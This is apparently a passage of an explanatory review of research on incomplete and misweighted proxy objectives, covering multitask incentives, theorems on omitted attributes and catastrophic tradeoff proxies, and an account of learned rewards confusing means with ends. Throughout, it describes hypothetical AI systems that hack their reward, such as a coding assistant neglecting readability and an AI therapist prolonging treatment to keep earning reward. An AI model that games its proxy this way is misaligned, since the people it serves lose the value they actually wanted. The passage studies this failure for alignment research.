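The teacher can work longer, so her budget isn't strictly fixed, but this doesn't protect the untested skills, because working an extra hour has a personal cost and taking an hour from those skills doesn't. The result does depend on assuming that teaching is worthless if it neglects them. If the teaching were worth 5(*p* + *q*), the two kinds of skill would be interchangeable. Its value would be 40 under a fixed wage. A bonus of 5 would lead the teacher to spend 13 hours on tested skills, raising the value to 65 at a personal cost of 12.5. The school and teacher together would be better off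 by 12.5, even though she would still spend no time on the untested skills.

The two kinds of teaching may also help each other. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best bonus for a teacher who does some of both when only one kind is measurable. If the test measures that kind exactly, the best bonus is

*V*ₚ − *V*_q × *K*ₚq / *K*_qq.

Here *V*ₚ is the value of a little more tested teaching, and *V*_q is the value of a little more untested teaching. *K*_qq is how much harder it gets for the teacher to add untested teaching as she does more of it, and *K*ₚq is how much harder it gets as she does more tested teaching. Suppose both values are 10 and *K*_qq is 2. If the tasks don't affect each other, *K*ₚq is 0 and the best bonus is 10. If tested teaching makes untested teaching harder, so that *K*ₚq is 1, the best bonus is only 5. If it makes untested teaching easier, so that *K*ₚq is −1, the best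 bonus is 15. If the tasks conflict strongly enough, the best bonus is negative, which means the school should penalise good test scores.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use their theory to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and commercial building contracts often have similar clauses. A homeowner can't easily measure courtesy or attention to detail, and a contractor in a hurry might neglect both. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality more easily. They acknowledge that these bonuses may also be rare because homeowners often change the design, which would make an agreed deadline meaningless.

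Weak incentives help the school because the teacher will do useful work without a bonus. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot, by contrast, only maximises its proxy. Halving every value of the proxy would not change which state scores highest, so the robot would still drive the omitted attributes to their minimum values.

### When an AI system neglects something only partly

A real AI system might fall somewhere between the teacher and the robot. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to an AI system that divides a fixed amount of effort between aspects of quality, only some of which its developers evaluate. The system's behaviour depends partly on the evaluation and partly on the developers' true aims, which training has instilled to some extent.

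The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the evaluation drives the system. If an aspect has a true weight *w* and the evaluation gives it a weight *r*, the system acts as if the aspect's weight were λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w*. An aspect that the developers don't evaluate gets a weight of only (1 − λ)*w*. Wang and Huang propose estimating λ by comparing how the system behaves with and without evaluation.

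Suppose a coding assistant divides 10 units of effort between making its code pass tests and making it readable. The quality of each aspect is the square root of the effort spent on it, and both aspects have a true weight of 1. The developers' evaluation also gives passing tests a weight of 1, but it leaves out readability.

| λ | Effort on passing tests | Effort on readability | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
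| 0 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 0.9 | 9.90 | 0.10 | 3.46 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The last row corresponds to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot, a case that Wang and Huang's model excludes because λ must be less than 1. In the other rows, the system always puts some effort into readability because the square root makes the first small amount of effort extremely productive. If quality were instead the natural logarithm of 1 plus effort, the system would stop working on readability once λ reached about 0.91.

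Wang and Huang prove that an unevaluated aspect never gets more effort than it should, and that true utility falls short of the best attainable. They conclude that reward hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug", which is stronger than what they prove. They establish an ideal proxy loss, which may be small, and they don't compare the result with the starting state. In the example, the loss is about 5% when λ is 0.5 and about 0.1% when λ is 0.1. Developers who could reduce λ could therefore remove most of the loss without ever evaluating readability.

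Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as AI systems gain more tools. Each tool adds an aspect of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 aspects, and 100 tools create at least 5,050. Developers who evaluate five aspects per tool would therefore cover at most 91% of the aspects with 10 tools, and at most about 10% with 100.

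Their earlier result doesn't imply that the distortion must get worse as coverage falls, though they infer that it does. Suppose the coding assistant had 100 equally important aspects of quality and its developers evaluated only one, with λ still at 0.5. That aspect would get about 4% of the effort instead of the 1% it should get, and the other 99 would share the rest equally. The loss would be about 0.5%, compared with 5% when the developers evaluated one aspect out of two.

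## When is the loss catastrophic?

When significance can't fall below 0, a department that maximises its publication count ends with a true utility of about 4.25. That is poor, but few people would call it a catastrophe. How much worse the result can get depends mainly on how far significance can fall.

### What happens when the floor is lower

Suppose only the floor of *y* changes in Neth's example, to *b*. True utility is still *x* + *y*, the proxy is *x*, and the budget is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. The department then lowers *y* to *b* and raises *x* to log₂(20 − 2^*b*).

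| Floor of significance | Extra papers, compared with a floor of 0 | Final true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 0.037 | 3.29 |
| −5 | 0.072 | −0.68 |
| −10 | 0.074 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 0.074 | −95.68 |

With a floor of −100, the department publishes less than 2% more than it would with a floor of 0, but true utility ends almost 100 units lower. Lowering significance from −10 to −100 raises *x* by only about 0.00007.

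The gain is so small because each unit cut from significance frees half as much budget as the one before. At −10, significance uses only about a thousandth of a unit of budget, so further cuts free almost nothing. But each cut still raises the publication count slightly, so a department that cares only about that count has no reason to stop.

The loss would also be almost impossible to foresee from the publication count, which rounds to 4.32 whether the floor is −5, −10 or −100. If the department had settled for 99% of the highest possible count, and had cut significance only as much as that required, true utility would have ended at about 3.5 even with a floor of −100.

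A floor of −100 can describe a real quantity that is never negative, because the sign depends on the scale. Let *p* = 2^*x* and *q* = 2^*y*. The budget is then *p* + *q* ≤ 20, and true utility is log₂*p* + log₂*q*. A *y* of −10 is a *q* of about 0.001, and a *y* of −100 is a *q* of practically zero. How low a floor is therefore depends on how bad things are when the attribute reaches it. For example, a person's supply of drinking water can't fall below zero, but having none is fatal.

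### The theorem on unlimited losses

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 generalises this pattern. As before, *C* measures resource use relative to the budget, and a problem is *u*-costly if maximising the proxy must bring true utility down to *u* or lower. The theorem proves that these two statements are equivalent:

- For every number *u*, the set of states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u* is compact.
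- For every number *u*, every continuous, strictly increasing proxy that leaves out at least one attribute, and every omitted attribute *k*, there is a number *B* such that the problem is *u*-costly if the floor of *k* is below *B*.

A set of states is *compact* if it includes its boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. So the first statement means, roughly, that anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction will eventually either exceed the budget or push true utility below *u*. In the two-value example, the budget keeps both attributes below about 4.32. If they must add to at least 3, neither can be lower than about −1.32, so the acceptable states lie within a small area.

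The first statement depends only on true utility and the budget, so floors matter only in the second. Because *B* comes last in the second statement, it can depend on the threshold, the proxy and the attribute. In the example, significance must be able to fall below about −1.3 for true utility to fall below 3, below about −4.3 for it to fall below 0, and below about −104.3 for it to fall below −100.

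True utility can fall below every threshold only if some omitted attribute has no floor, so a fixed floor doesn't justify Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's description of the robot's states as "unboundedly undesirable in the limit". But one low floor is enough for a catastrophe, and it can belong to any omitted attribute. A designer who leaves out ten attributes is still at risk if only one of them can fall far.

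The proof is similar to that of Theorem 1, under which omitted attributes end at their minimum values. The two-value example with a threshold of 3 illustrates the result.

1. Consider every state that fits the budget and is worth at least 3. Because this set is compact, one of its states has the highest publication count. That state is about (4.29, −1.29).
2. Lower significance slightly from there and spend the freed budget on papers. The count is now higher than in any state worth at least 3.
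3. If the floor of significance is below −1.29, the new state is feasible. The states with the highest counts are therefore all worth less than 3.
4. The robot must eventually bring the count as close as possible to its maximum, so it must end up among those states.

A referee for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper, wrote that the theorem roughly means an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if some region of the space is arbitrarily bad. The criticism is fair, because the bad region comes from the assumption about floors. But the theorem also shows why an optimiser would move into that region, since the proxy's highest values lie there whichever attributes it leaves out.

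### Diminishing returns and rising costs

Compactness is hard to check directly, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer a simpler test. Their Proposition 1 uses sensitivity, the gain in true utility per unit of budget spent on an attribute. Compactness holds if:

1. the sensitivity of every attribute never rises as the attribute increases, and tends to 0;
2. true utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute;
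3. the resources needed per unit of any attribute never drop below some fixed positive amount.

Sensitivity can fall because each extra unit of an attribute adds less benefit, or because it takes more resources. The second happens in Neth's example. The first happens if the budget is *x* + *y* ≤ 5 and true utility is −2^(−*x*) − 2^(−*y*). An extra unit of papers then always means giving up one unit of significance, but it adds less utility as papers increase, and each unit of significance given up removes more utility as significance decreases.

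The best state here is (2.5, 2.5), worth about −0.35. If the department maximises *x* and the floor of *y* is 0, it ends at (5, 0), worth about −1.03. If the floor is −10, it ends at (15, −10), worth about −1,024. This time the proxy triples from 5 to 15, but the extra papers add only about 0.03 to true utility.

There may be no danger if the benefit and cost of each extra unit stay constant. If true utility is *x* + *y* and the budget is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, the department can keep trading significance for papers forever and true utility will stay at 5.

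The three conditions in Proposition 1 are sufficient for compactness but not necessary, so a problem that fails them may still be dangerous. Neth's example satisfies compactness but breaks the third condition, because the resources needed for a unit of significance shrink towards zero as significance falls. The second condition excludes cases where one attribute makes another more valuable, such as the school that needs both tested and untested skills. The NeurIPS referee called this condition "an incredibly strong assumption".

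### A proxy that does no harm

Neth also gives a case in which optimising an incomplete proxy maximises true utility. True utility is *x* + 2*y*, the budget is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, and the proxy is *y*. With both floors at 0, maximising *y* leads to (0, 5), the best feasible state, with a true utility of 10. The omitted attribute ends at its floor, as Theorem 1 requires, but this is optimal because each unit of *x* given up allows another unit of *y*, which adds twice as much utility.

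Lowering the floor of *x* even helps. If *x* can fall to −10, the optimiser ends at (−10, 15), worth 20. This doesn't contradict Theorem 2, which assumes compactness. Compactness fails here because *x* can keep falling and *y* rising without breaking the budget or reducing the value.

But even when compactness fails, and Theorem 2 no longer guarantees that every incomplete proxy is disastrous, a particular proxy may still be. In the same problem, a designer who counts *x* and omits *y* gets a state worth 5 when both floors are 0. If *y* can fall to −10, the result is (15, −10), worth −5, and if *y* can fall to −100, it is (105, −100), worth −95.

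### Are the floors really low?

Neth has two objections to using Theorem 2 to explain why proxies fail. One is that the theorem doesn't show that any floor is low.

Neth gives an example in which compactness holds and the proxy is still harmless. The budget is 2^(*x* + 3) + 2^*y* ≤ 20, the minimum value of both *x* and *y* is 0, true utility is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy is *y*. Since *x* uses a lot of the budget and adds relatively little to true utility, the best state has *x* = 0. Maximising *y* leads to that same state, about (0, 3.58), where true utility is about 7.17. If *x* could fall to −10, maximising *y* would give a true utility of about −1.4.

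To apply the theorem, someone therefore has to find out what the world would be like with an omitted attribute at its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that things must become bad enough before the attribute reaches that minimum, but one can't tell from their model whether this is true of, say, community well-being. Answering that requires knowledge of well-being itself, which may be hard to get if people left it out because they couldn't measure it.

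### What if there is a limit to how bad things can get?

The other objection is that compactness excludes every utility function with a lower limit. Suppose true utility can never go below 0, and set the threshold *u* at 0. Every state that fits the budget meets the threshold. Lowering an attribute only reduces resource use, so this set includes states with arbitrarily low attributes and isn't compact.

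Neth considers this too strict, because maximising a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a worst possible outcome. There are also independent reasons to want limits on utility. Without them, a tiny chance of an extreme enough outcome can outweigh everything else in a decision.

To illustrate the objection, Neth changes true utility in the two-value example from *x* + *y* to the sigmoid function

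σ(*x* + *y*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*x* + *y*)),

which always lies between 0 and 1. This changes the numbers but not the order of the states. The best state is still about (3.32, 3.32), now worth 0.999, and maximising *x* still leads to the corner. Compactness fails, although the department behaves just as it did before.

This objection is weaker than it seems, because the proof of Theorem 2 deals with one threshold at a time. With the sigmoid, the set of acceptable states is compact for every threshold above 0, so the proof still shows that a low enough floor will bring true utility below 0.01. In this example, any floor below about −8.9 is low enough. Most of the result would hold if the theorem required compactness only for thresholds above the worst possible value.

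Other functions with a lower limit do prevent a large loss. Suppose true utility is σ(*x*) + σ(*y*), so that each attribute contributes at most 1. The best state has a utility of about 1.93. However far significance falls, the department still gets about 0.99 from its papers, which is roughly half of that maximum. But with σ(*x* + *y*), a low enough significance can destroy almost all the value, because no feasible number of papers can make up for it.

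Cross and colleagues' definition of catastrophe does not require unlimited losses. Their catastrophe level η must be below the best value in the world and can be as low as the worst. Optimising an η-catastrophic objective leaves people worse off than the best value by at least the difference between that value and η. When utility is σ(*x* + *y*) and the floor is −10, maximising papers results in a utility of about 0.003, so nearly all the available value is lost even though utility can never be negative.

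### Neth's balance conditions

Neth proposes to replace compactness with conditions on the attributes that the proxy omits. *Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state with the highest true utility has at least one omitted attribute above its floor. Maximising the proxy sends every omitted attribute to its floor, so under Minimal Balance it can't produce a state with the highest true utility.

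*Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute starts above its floor, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. Maximising the proxy must then lead to a worse state than the starting one. A department satisfies this condition if its current research is better than any amount of wholly insignificant research it could produce.

Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance. Under Actual Balance, the starting state is better than any state with the attribute at its floor. The best feasible state is at least as good as the starting state, so its attribute must also be above the floor. The reverse doesn't hold. In the two-value example with a floor of 0, if the department starts at (2, 2), Minimal Balance holds because the best state has a significance of about 3.32. But Actual Balance fails, because (4.25, 0) is worth 4.25 and the starting state is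 worth only 4. If the department starts at (3, 3), worth 6, both conditions hold.

Neither balance condition requires unlimited losses. Minimal Balance depends only on which states have the highest true utility, and Actual Balance depends only on how states rank by true utility. Compactness also depends on the utility values themselves, so it can appear or disappear when those values change but the ranking stays the same, as happened with the sigmoid.

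Neth supports Minimal Balance by comparing the attributes to people bargaining over a shared budget. A reasonable bargain would give something to at least one of the people whom the proxy fails to represent. The comparison is only suggestive. In John Nash's bargaining solution, which Neth cites, the parties maximise the product of their gains, so everyone who could gain gets something. But the best state can give an attribute nothing, as it does with *x* in the harmless example above, where *y* is always a better use of the budget.

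### Does Actual Balance explain the loss?

With one counted attribute and one omitted attribute, Actual Balance holds exactly when there is a loss, so assuming it can look like assuming what it is meant to explain. In the two-value example, the best state with significance at its floor is the one with the most papers, which is also the state the optimiser reaches. Assuming that the starting state is better than every state with significance at its floor is therefore the same as assuming that it is better than the optimiser's final state.

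With more attributes, Actual Balance can be a stronger condition than necessary. The content recommender from earlier starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with a true utility of 16. If only diversity were at its floor, the other three attributes could be about 5.77 each, giving a true utility of 17.3. The same total is possible if only well-being is at its floor. Since 17.3 is above 16, Actual Balance fails for both attributes. Yet when the optimiser maximises revenue and engagement together, true utility still falls from 16 to 14.14.

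A weaker condition would cover this case. The starting state only has to be better than every feasible state in which all the omitted attributes are at their floors at once. That is enough because, by Theorem 1, all the omitted attributes end up at their floors. In the recommender, such states are worth at most 14.14.

So Actual Balance explains little about why losing an attribute is bad, but it makes the question easier to think about. Nobody has to predict the optimiser's route or know exactly how the proxy weighs the things it counts. The head of department only has to ask whether any number of insignificant papers could make up for the loss of significance. If the answer is no, every proxy that leaves out significance will eventually make things worse.

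Neth also appeals to Chesterton's fence, the parable in which someone should learn why a fence is there before removing it. If things are the way they are for some reason, a radical change that destroys an unmeasured attribute will probably do harm. This argument is more convincing for a department that already does decent research than for one doing badly, because a very bad starting state is easy to improve on, even with a crude proxy.

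### Measuring the size of the loss

Minimal Balance guarantees a positive ideal proxy loss, which is the shortfall in true utility from the best feasible state. Actual Balance guarantees a positive actual proxy loss, which is the shortfall from the starting state. Either loss can still be trivially small. If several states maximise the proxy, Neth suggests calculating the loss from the one with the lowest true utility, which gives the worst case.

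The table compares the ideal loss under the two versions of true utility in the department's case.

| Floor of significance | Ideal loss when utility is *x* + *y* | Ideal loss when utility is σ(*x* + *y*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 0.013 |
| −5 | 7.3 | 0.66 |
| −10 | 12.3 | 0.995 |
| −100 | 102.3 | 0.999 |

Minimal Balance holds in every row, and so does Actual Balance if the department starts at (3, 3). Yet under the sigmoid, the loss is about 1% of the available value in the top row and nearly all of it in the bottom two. The balance conditions don't distinguish these cases because Neth designed them to use only the ranking of states. Judging whether a loss is catastrophic requires knowing how much worse one state is than another.

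The value of preventing a further fall also differs between the two columns. Under *x* + *y*, a drop in the floor from −10 to −100 adds 90 to the loss. Under the sigmoid, it adds almost nothing, because the department has already lost nearly everything at −10.

Loss is harder to measure when outcomes depend on chance. Neth points out that the results still hold if each attribute stands for an expected value. True utility then depends only on averages, and an average can look acceptable despite a small chance of disaster. Suppose significance has a 99% chance of being 10 and a 1% chance of being −990. Its expected value is 0, so in this version of the model the gamble is equivalent to a guaranteed significance of 0.

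### How soon the loss arrives

All of these results show where true utility ends up in the long run if the optimiser keeps going, but they put no limit on how long that takes. Neth quotes John Maynard Keynes's remark that "in the long run we are all dead", but thinks it would be foolish to count on dying before the proxy fails.

Suppose the floor of significance is −100 and the department has just reached the Pareto frontier at (3.58, 3). Theorem 2 applies equally whether the department closes half of the remaining gap between its publication count and the maximum every month or every minute. At the monthly rate, significance will fall by about one unit a month and take more than eight years to get close to the floor. At the faster rate, it will get there in less than two hours.

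The results don't establish when the harm begins either. Actual Balance holds whether the department starts at (3, 3), with unspent budget, or at (3.58, 3), where the harm begins at once. To predict how much time people would have to notice the harm and stop, a model would need further assumptions about the optimiser's speed and route.

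## Can wrong weights alone cause a catastrophe?

Even if a proxy includes everything people care about and only its weights are wrong, maximising it can destroy nearly everything of value. Whether it does depends on the shape of the budget and on whether more of one good can make up for the loss of another.

### Straight and curved budgets

Suppose people care about two goods, *a* and *b*, each with a floor of 0. True utility is 2*a* + *b*, but the designers have swapped the weights, so the proxy is *a* + 2*b*.

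If the budget is *a* + *b* ≤ 10, whose edge is a straight line, the optimiser puts everything into *b* and ends at (0, 10), where true utility is 10 out of a possible 20. If the budget is *a*² + *b*² ≤ 100, whose edge is an arc, it ends at about (4.47, 8.94), where true utility is 17.9 out of a possible 22.4.

The table adds the case where people need both goods, so true utility is *a* × *b*. The proxy is *a* + 2*b* in every case.

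| True utility | Budget | Best attainable | Result of maximising the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2*a* + *b* | straight | 20 | 10 |
| 2*a* + *b* | curved | 22.4 | 17.9 |
| *a* × *b* | straight | 25 | 0 |
| *a* × *b* | curved | 50 | 40 |

On the straight budget, one more unit of *b* always means one unit less of *a*. If the first exchange raises the proxy, so does every later one, and the optimiser continues until no *a* remains. On the curved budget, each additional unit of *b* requires giving up more *a* than the last. At (4.47, 8.94), a little more *b* would mean giving up twice as much *a*. The optimiser stops there because *b* has exactly twice the weight of *a* in the proxy.

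Losing all of *a* is much worse when true utility is *a* × *b*, because no amount of *b* can make up for it. Food and water are roughly like this. With a proxy of *a* + 1.01*b*, whose weights are only slightly wrong, the optimiser would still spend the whole straight budget on *b* and leave people with zero utility. On the curved budget, the same error would reduce utility by less than 0.003 out of 50.

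If people can replace one good with another and no attribute can fall below 0, wrong weights do limited damage. When true utility is 2*a* + *b*, the proxy *a* + 2*b* is always between half and double the true utility. The optimiser's final state scores at least as high on the proxy as the best state does, so its true utility must be at least a quarter of the best state's. This bound holds for any budget, but it fails if attributes can be negative. If *a* could fall to −100 on the straight budget, the optimiser would end at (−100, 110), where true utility is −90.

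### How much a small weight helps

The university department example shows how much a small weight differs from no weight. True utility is again *x* + *y*, where *x* is the number of papers and *y* is their significance, and the budget is Neth's, 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. Suppose significance can fall to −100 and the proxy is *x* + *wy*. The optimiser ends up using *w* times as much of the budget on significance as on papers, unless significance reaches its floor first.

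| Weight on significance, *w* | Papers | Significance | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 0.5 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 0.1 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 0.01 | 4.31 | −2.34 | 1.97 |
| 0 | 4.32 | −100 | −95.68 |

If the correct weight on significance is halved, the department loses less than 3% of the best attainable utility. Even a weight of 0.01 prevents most of the disaster that follows from omitting significance altogether. Each tenfold cut in the weight lowers significance by only about 3.3 units, so significance would fall to −100 only if the weight were below about 4 × 10⁻³².

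With a floor of 0, a small weight on significance may not help at all. Near that floor, the department gives up 19 units of significance for each extra unit of papers. If the proxy's weight on significance is 1/19 or less, this trade keeps raising the proxy score until significance reaches 0. The department finishes at (4.25, 0), the same point it would reach if the proxy ignored significance.

### The theorem on tradeoff proxies

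Cross and colleagues study this problem in general. In their attributes framework, both true utility and the proxy are continuous functions that rise whenever any attribute rises. Training guarantees that the AI system's objective has this form, which makes it a tradeoff proxy, but not that it trades attributes off at the right rates.

The framework requires only that the feasible set be bounded, meaning that no attribute can rise or fall without limit, and has no separate cost function. A tradeoff proxy is η-catastrophic if it brings expected true utility down to η or lower. The paper's Theorem 6.1 states that such a proxy exists if and only if some state on the Pareto frontier has a true utility of η or less. The frontier includes boundary states that feasible states can approach but not reach.

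One half of the proof is short. A state off the frontier can't maximise a tradeoff proxy, because another state has more of some attribute and no less of the rest. Optimisation therefore leads to a state on the frontier, so if every frontier state is worth more than η, the result will be too.

For the other half, Cross and colleagues show how to build a proxy that is highest at any chosen frontier state. Every state that improves on the chosen one in some attribute, without being worse in another, lies outside the feasible set. This leaves room for a surface that bends around those better states and touches the feasible set only at the chosen state. They then construct a strictly increasing function that has the same value everywhere on this surface and lower values throughout the rest of the feasible set. On the straight budget, for example, the proxy

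min(*a* − 2, *b* − 8) + (*a* + *b*)/10

rises with both goods and is highest at (2, 8).

So at worst, a tradeoff proxy leads to the worst state on the frontier. When true utility is 2*a* + *b*, that state is (0, 10) on both the straight and the curved budget, with a true utility of 10. Swapping the weights was enough to reach it on the straight budget. On the curved budget, no weighted sum with a positive weight on *a* leads there, but the proxy *b* + *a*³/1000 does. This proxy always rises with *a*, but the first small amounts of *a* add almost nothing to it, so the optimiser chooses none.

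The theorem therefore covers much more than wrong weights in the ordinary sense. The relative weights in its proxies can change from one state to the next, and some of the worst proxies give an attribute almost no weight just when it is about to run out. If designers could guarantee that each attribute always kept a reasonable weight, a curved budget would protect them from many of these cases.

### The restaurant

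Cross and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an AI system that buys a restaurant's ingredients and prepares its meals. The system's objective includes the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. Better ingredients raise satisfaction but leave money for fewer meals. By the theorem, some tradeoff proxy leads the system to sacrifice satisfaction completely and serve as many meals as it can.

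With plausible numbers, this looks fairly easy to do by accident. Suppose the system has $1,000, and each meal costs $2 plus $1 for every point of average satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10. The owners want a compromise, perhaps 200 meals at a satisfaction of 3. They give the system a proxy that adds the number of meals to the satisfaction score, counting each point of satisfaction as 40 or 45 meals.

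| Satisfaction | Meals served | Proxy if a point counts as 40 meals | Proxy if a point counts as 45 meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 3 | 200 | 320 | 335 |
| 10 | 83 | 483 | 533 |

If the objective values a point of satisfaction at 40 meals, the system serves 500 meals that nobody likes, and at 45 it serves 83 excellent ones. No weight produces the compromise. The first point of satisfaction reduces the number of meals by 167 and the last by only about 8, so if any improvement in the food raises the weighted score, the largest improvement raises it most. The frontier curves inwards, which is even worse for a weighted sum than a straight line. Frontiers often have this shape when the same money has to pay for both quantity and quality, because improving quality costs more when there are more items to improve.

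The owners could get their compromise with a proxy that multiplied meals by a suitable function of satisfaction. To choose that function, they would need to know how the value of satisfaction changes as satisfaction falls, which is harder than choosing a single number.

The example also treats the choice as a one-time decision. Over several months, customers who disliked the food would stop coming, and the number of meals served would fall. A system that planned far enough ahead would have a reason to keep customers satisfied even if its proxy gave satisfaction very little weight.

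### Can a tradeoff proxy lead to the worst possible state?

Cross and colleagues call a proxy "catastrophic" if it lowers true utility to the lowest value in the feasible set. Their Corollary 6.1 identifies the feasible sets in which this can happen for some choice of true utility and tradeoff proxy. The set or its boundary must contain a state that can't be compared with any other, because every other state has more of at least one attribute and less of another.

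The paper's example is a rhombus-shaped feasible set. Its corners could be (0, 10), (6, 6), (10, 0) and (4, 4), for instance, with true utility 2*a* + *b* and the proxy *a* + 2*b*. Maximising the proxy then leads to (0, 10), which has the highest proxy value in the rhombus, 20, but the lowest true utility, 10.

They describe this shape as "possible, but not terribly natural". They don't explain why, but it's probably because people can usually waste resources. Under an ordinary budget, anyone who can reach (0, 10) can also reach (0, 9), which is worse. In the rhombus, nobody can reduce *b* from 10 without also increasing *a*. A similar restriction does arise when people must divide a fixed total. If a council must fill exactly 10 seats from two districts, one district can lose a seat only if the other gains one, so no division can be compared with any other.

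At the opposite extreme, the feasible set allows no harmful tradeoff proxy, which Cross and colleagues consider equally unnatural. For example, if *a* and *b* had separate upper limits of 4, every tradeoff proxy would lead to (4, 4).

The corollary is less reassuring than it sounds. When true utility is *a* × *b* and the budget line is straight, maximising *a* + 2*b* leads to (0, 10), which is worth 0, the same as having nothing. The framework technically excludes this utility function, because more *b* adds no value when *a* is 0. Adding (*a* + *b*)/100 to true utility would bring it within the framework. The state (0, 10) would then be worth 0.1 and (0, 0) would be worth 0, so the result would no longer count as a total catastrophe, though people would hardly notice the difference. In the council's case, by contrast, a "catastrophic" proxy might lead only to a slightly unfair division of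 seats.

### Would training produce such a proxy?

Theorem 6.1 proves that a bad proxy exists, but not that anyone is likely to end up with one. When the department's significance can fall to −100, a frontier state worth −95.68 exists, so by the theorem some tradeoff proxy leads there. But a weighted sum would lead there only if its weight on significance were implausibly small. The theorem doesn't distinguish such a proxy from one a careless designer might easily write. Cross and colleagues leave open how likely training is to produce a catastrophic proxy, both here and in the paper's two other frameworks, which limit how often a proxy may disagree with true utility.

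*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes one way a common training method could produce a harmful error. In its opening example, an AI assistant watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, eating vegetables is an *instrumental goal*, a means to something else, and health is the *terminal goal*, which she wants for its own sake. An assistant that confuses the two will cook more vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

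The model has three states. An agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε and takes the agent to the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. It can stay there or move on to the terminal goal, where it receives a large reward *M* before returning to the common state. People want the agent to earn the highest average reward per step.

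Suppose *M* is 100 and ε is 1/100. An agent that always moves on completes the cycle in 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state. It earns 99 per cycle, or about 0.97 per step. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

Now suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives a reward of 1 at the instrumental goal. Completing the cycle earns 101 on the proxy, or about 0.99 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 1 per step, so the agent stays there forever. An error of 2 points, when the terminal goal is worth 100, changes its behaviour from nearly the best to the worst. If the proxy had given the instrumental goal a reward of 0.5, the agent would have behaved perfectly.

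The agent's budget is its time, so any step spent on the means can't be spent working towards the end. The proxy gives the same reward for every step in a given state, however long the agent has been there. The feasible ways to divide its time form a triangle, so a small change in the rewards can move the optimum from one corner to another, as it did on the straight budget.

This proxy isn't a tradeoff proxy, because it rewards something that lowers true utility. But the result doesn't depend on that sign error. If the true reward at the instrumental goal were 0.1, the agent would still stay there, earning 0.1 per step when it could have earned 0.98.

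### How learning from choices can reward the means

Marklund and colleagues measure how far a proxy confuses means with ends by treating it as a mixture. A fraction β of the proxy comes from each state's long-run value, which includes the rewards that the state leads to later, and the rest comes from its immediate reward. In the example with *M* at 100, a β of just over 2% traps the agent. Their Theorem 1 shows that any fixed β above 0 traps the agent if *M* is large enough and ε small enough. However, once *M* and ε are fixed, a small enough β is harmless.

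Designers sometimes introduce this error deliberately, because rewarding progress helps a system learn faster. It can also arise when a system learns its reward from people's choices. A common method, which Christiano and colleagues described in 2017, assumes that people choose between two sequences of events based on the rewards within each one. If people also consider what is likely to happen afterwards, the system learns long-run value as if it were immediate reward.

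Marklund and colleagues work out the result for people who compare single steps from the same starting state. They assume that people judge long-run value correctly and that the method has unlimited data linking all the states. The learned reward then equals each state's long-run value, apart from a constant. In the example, if the common state's learned reward is set to 0, the terminal goal's is about 99 and the instrumental goal's is about 97. The agent can collect 97 at every step by staying at the instrumental goal, so it never moves on. With ε at 1/100, this happens whenever *M* is more than about 1.01.

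These assumptions are strong, and the proof covers only the three-state example. The paper acknowledges that real learned rewards are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value. It still predicts similar problems wherever an agent can rarely revisit the states people want most, but can easily return to unrewarding states that lead to them. It cites a video-game agent that stayed at the top of a ladder without completing the level.

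Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask patients to resist a compulsion for about a minute, then for longer and longer. An AI system that learned from therapists' choices might give a reward for each short success. A cured patient would leave and provide no further reward, so the system could score highest by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely. A responsible provider would notice and correct this, but the researchers warn that the system might then pursue some other intermediate step in the same way.

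## How exact must an objective be to rule out catastrophe?

Designers can compare a proxy with true utility and correct the errors they find before anyone optimises the proxy. But each comparison and each detail added to the objective takes time, so designers can't correct every error and need to know how much accuracy is enough.

### When one wrong value is enough

Cross and colleagues begin with a world that has a finite number of states. True utility and the proxy both give each state a value between 0, the worst imaginable outcome, and 1, the best. The *disagreement rate* is the share of states where the two values differ. The designers can guarantee that this rate is at most β, but they don't know which of the proxy's values are wrong.

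Theorem 4.1 covers worlds where people value some states more than others but consider none perfect, so that true utility is always below 1. In these worlds, some catastrophic proxy (one that leads to the worst possible state) meets the designers' guarantee if and only if β is at least 1 divided by the number of states. A single wrong value can therefore be enough, so the designers would have to exclude every error to exclude every catastrophic proxy.

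The proof takes an accurate proxy and changes the value of the worst state to 1. No other state scores as highly, so the optimiser chooses it. The same thing happened at the railway junction described earlier, where two switches gave four settings and the best was worth 0.9. The proxy was wrong about only one setting, the one that caused the collision, so its disagreement rate was 1/4.

Each extra switch doubles the number of settings. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings, and β would have to be below about one in a million. If one value was wrong and testers checked 100,000 different settings at random, they would have less than a 10% chance of finding it.

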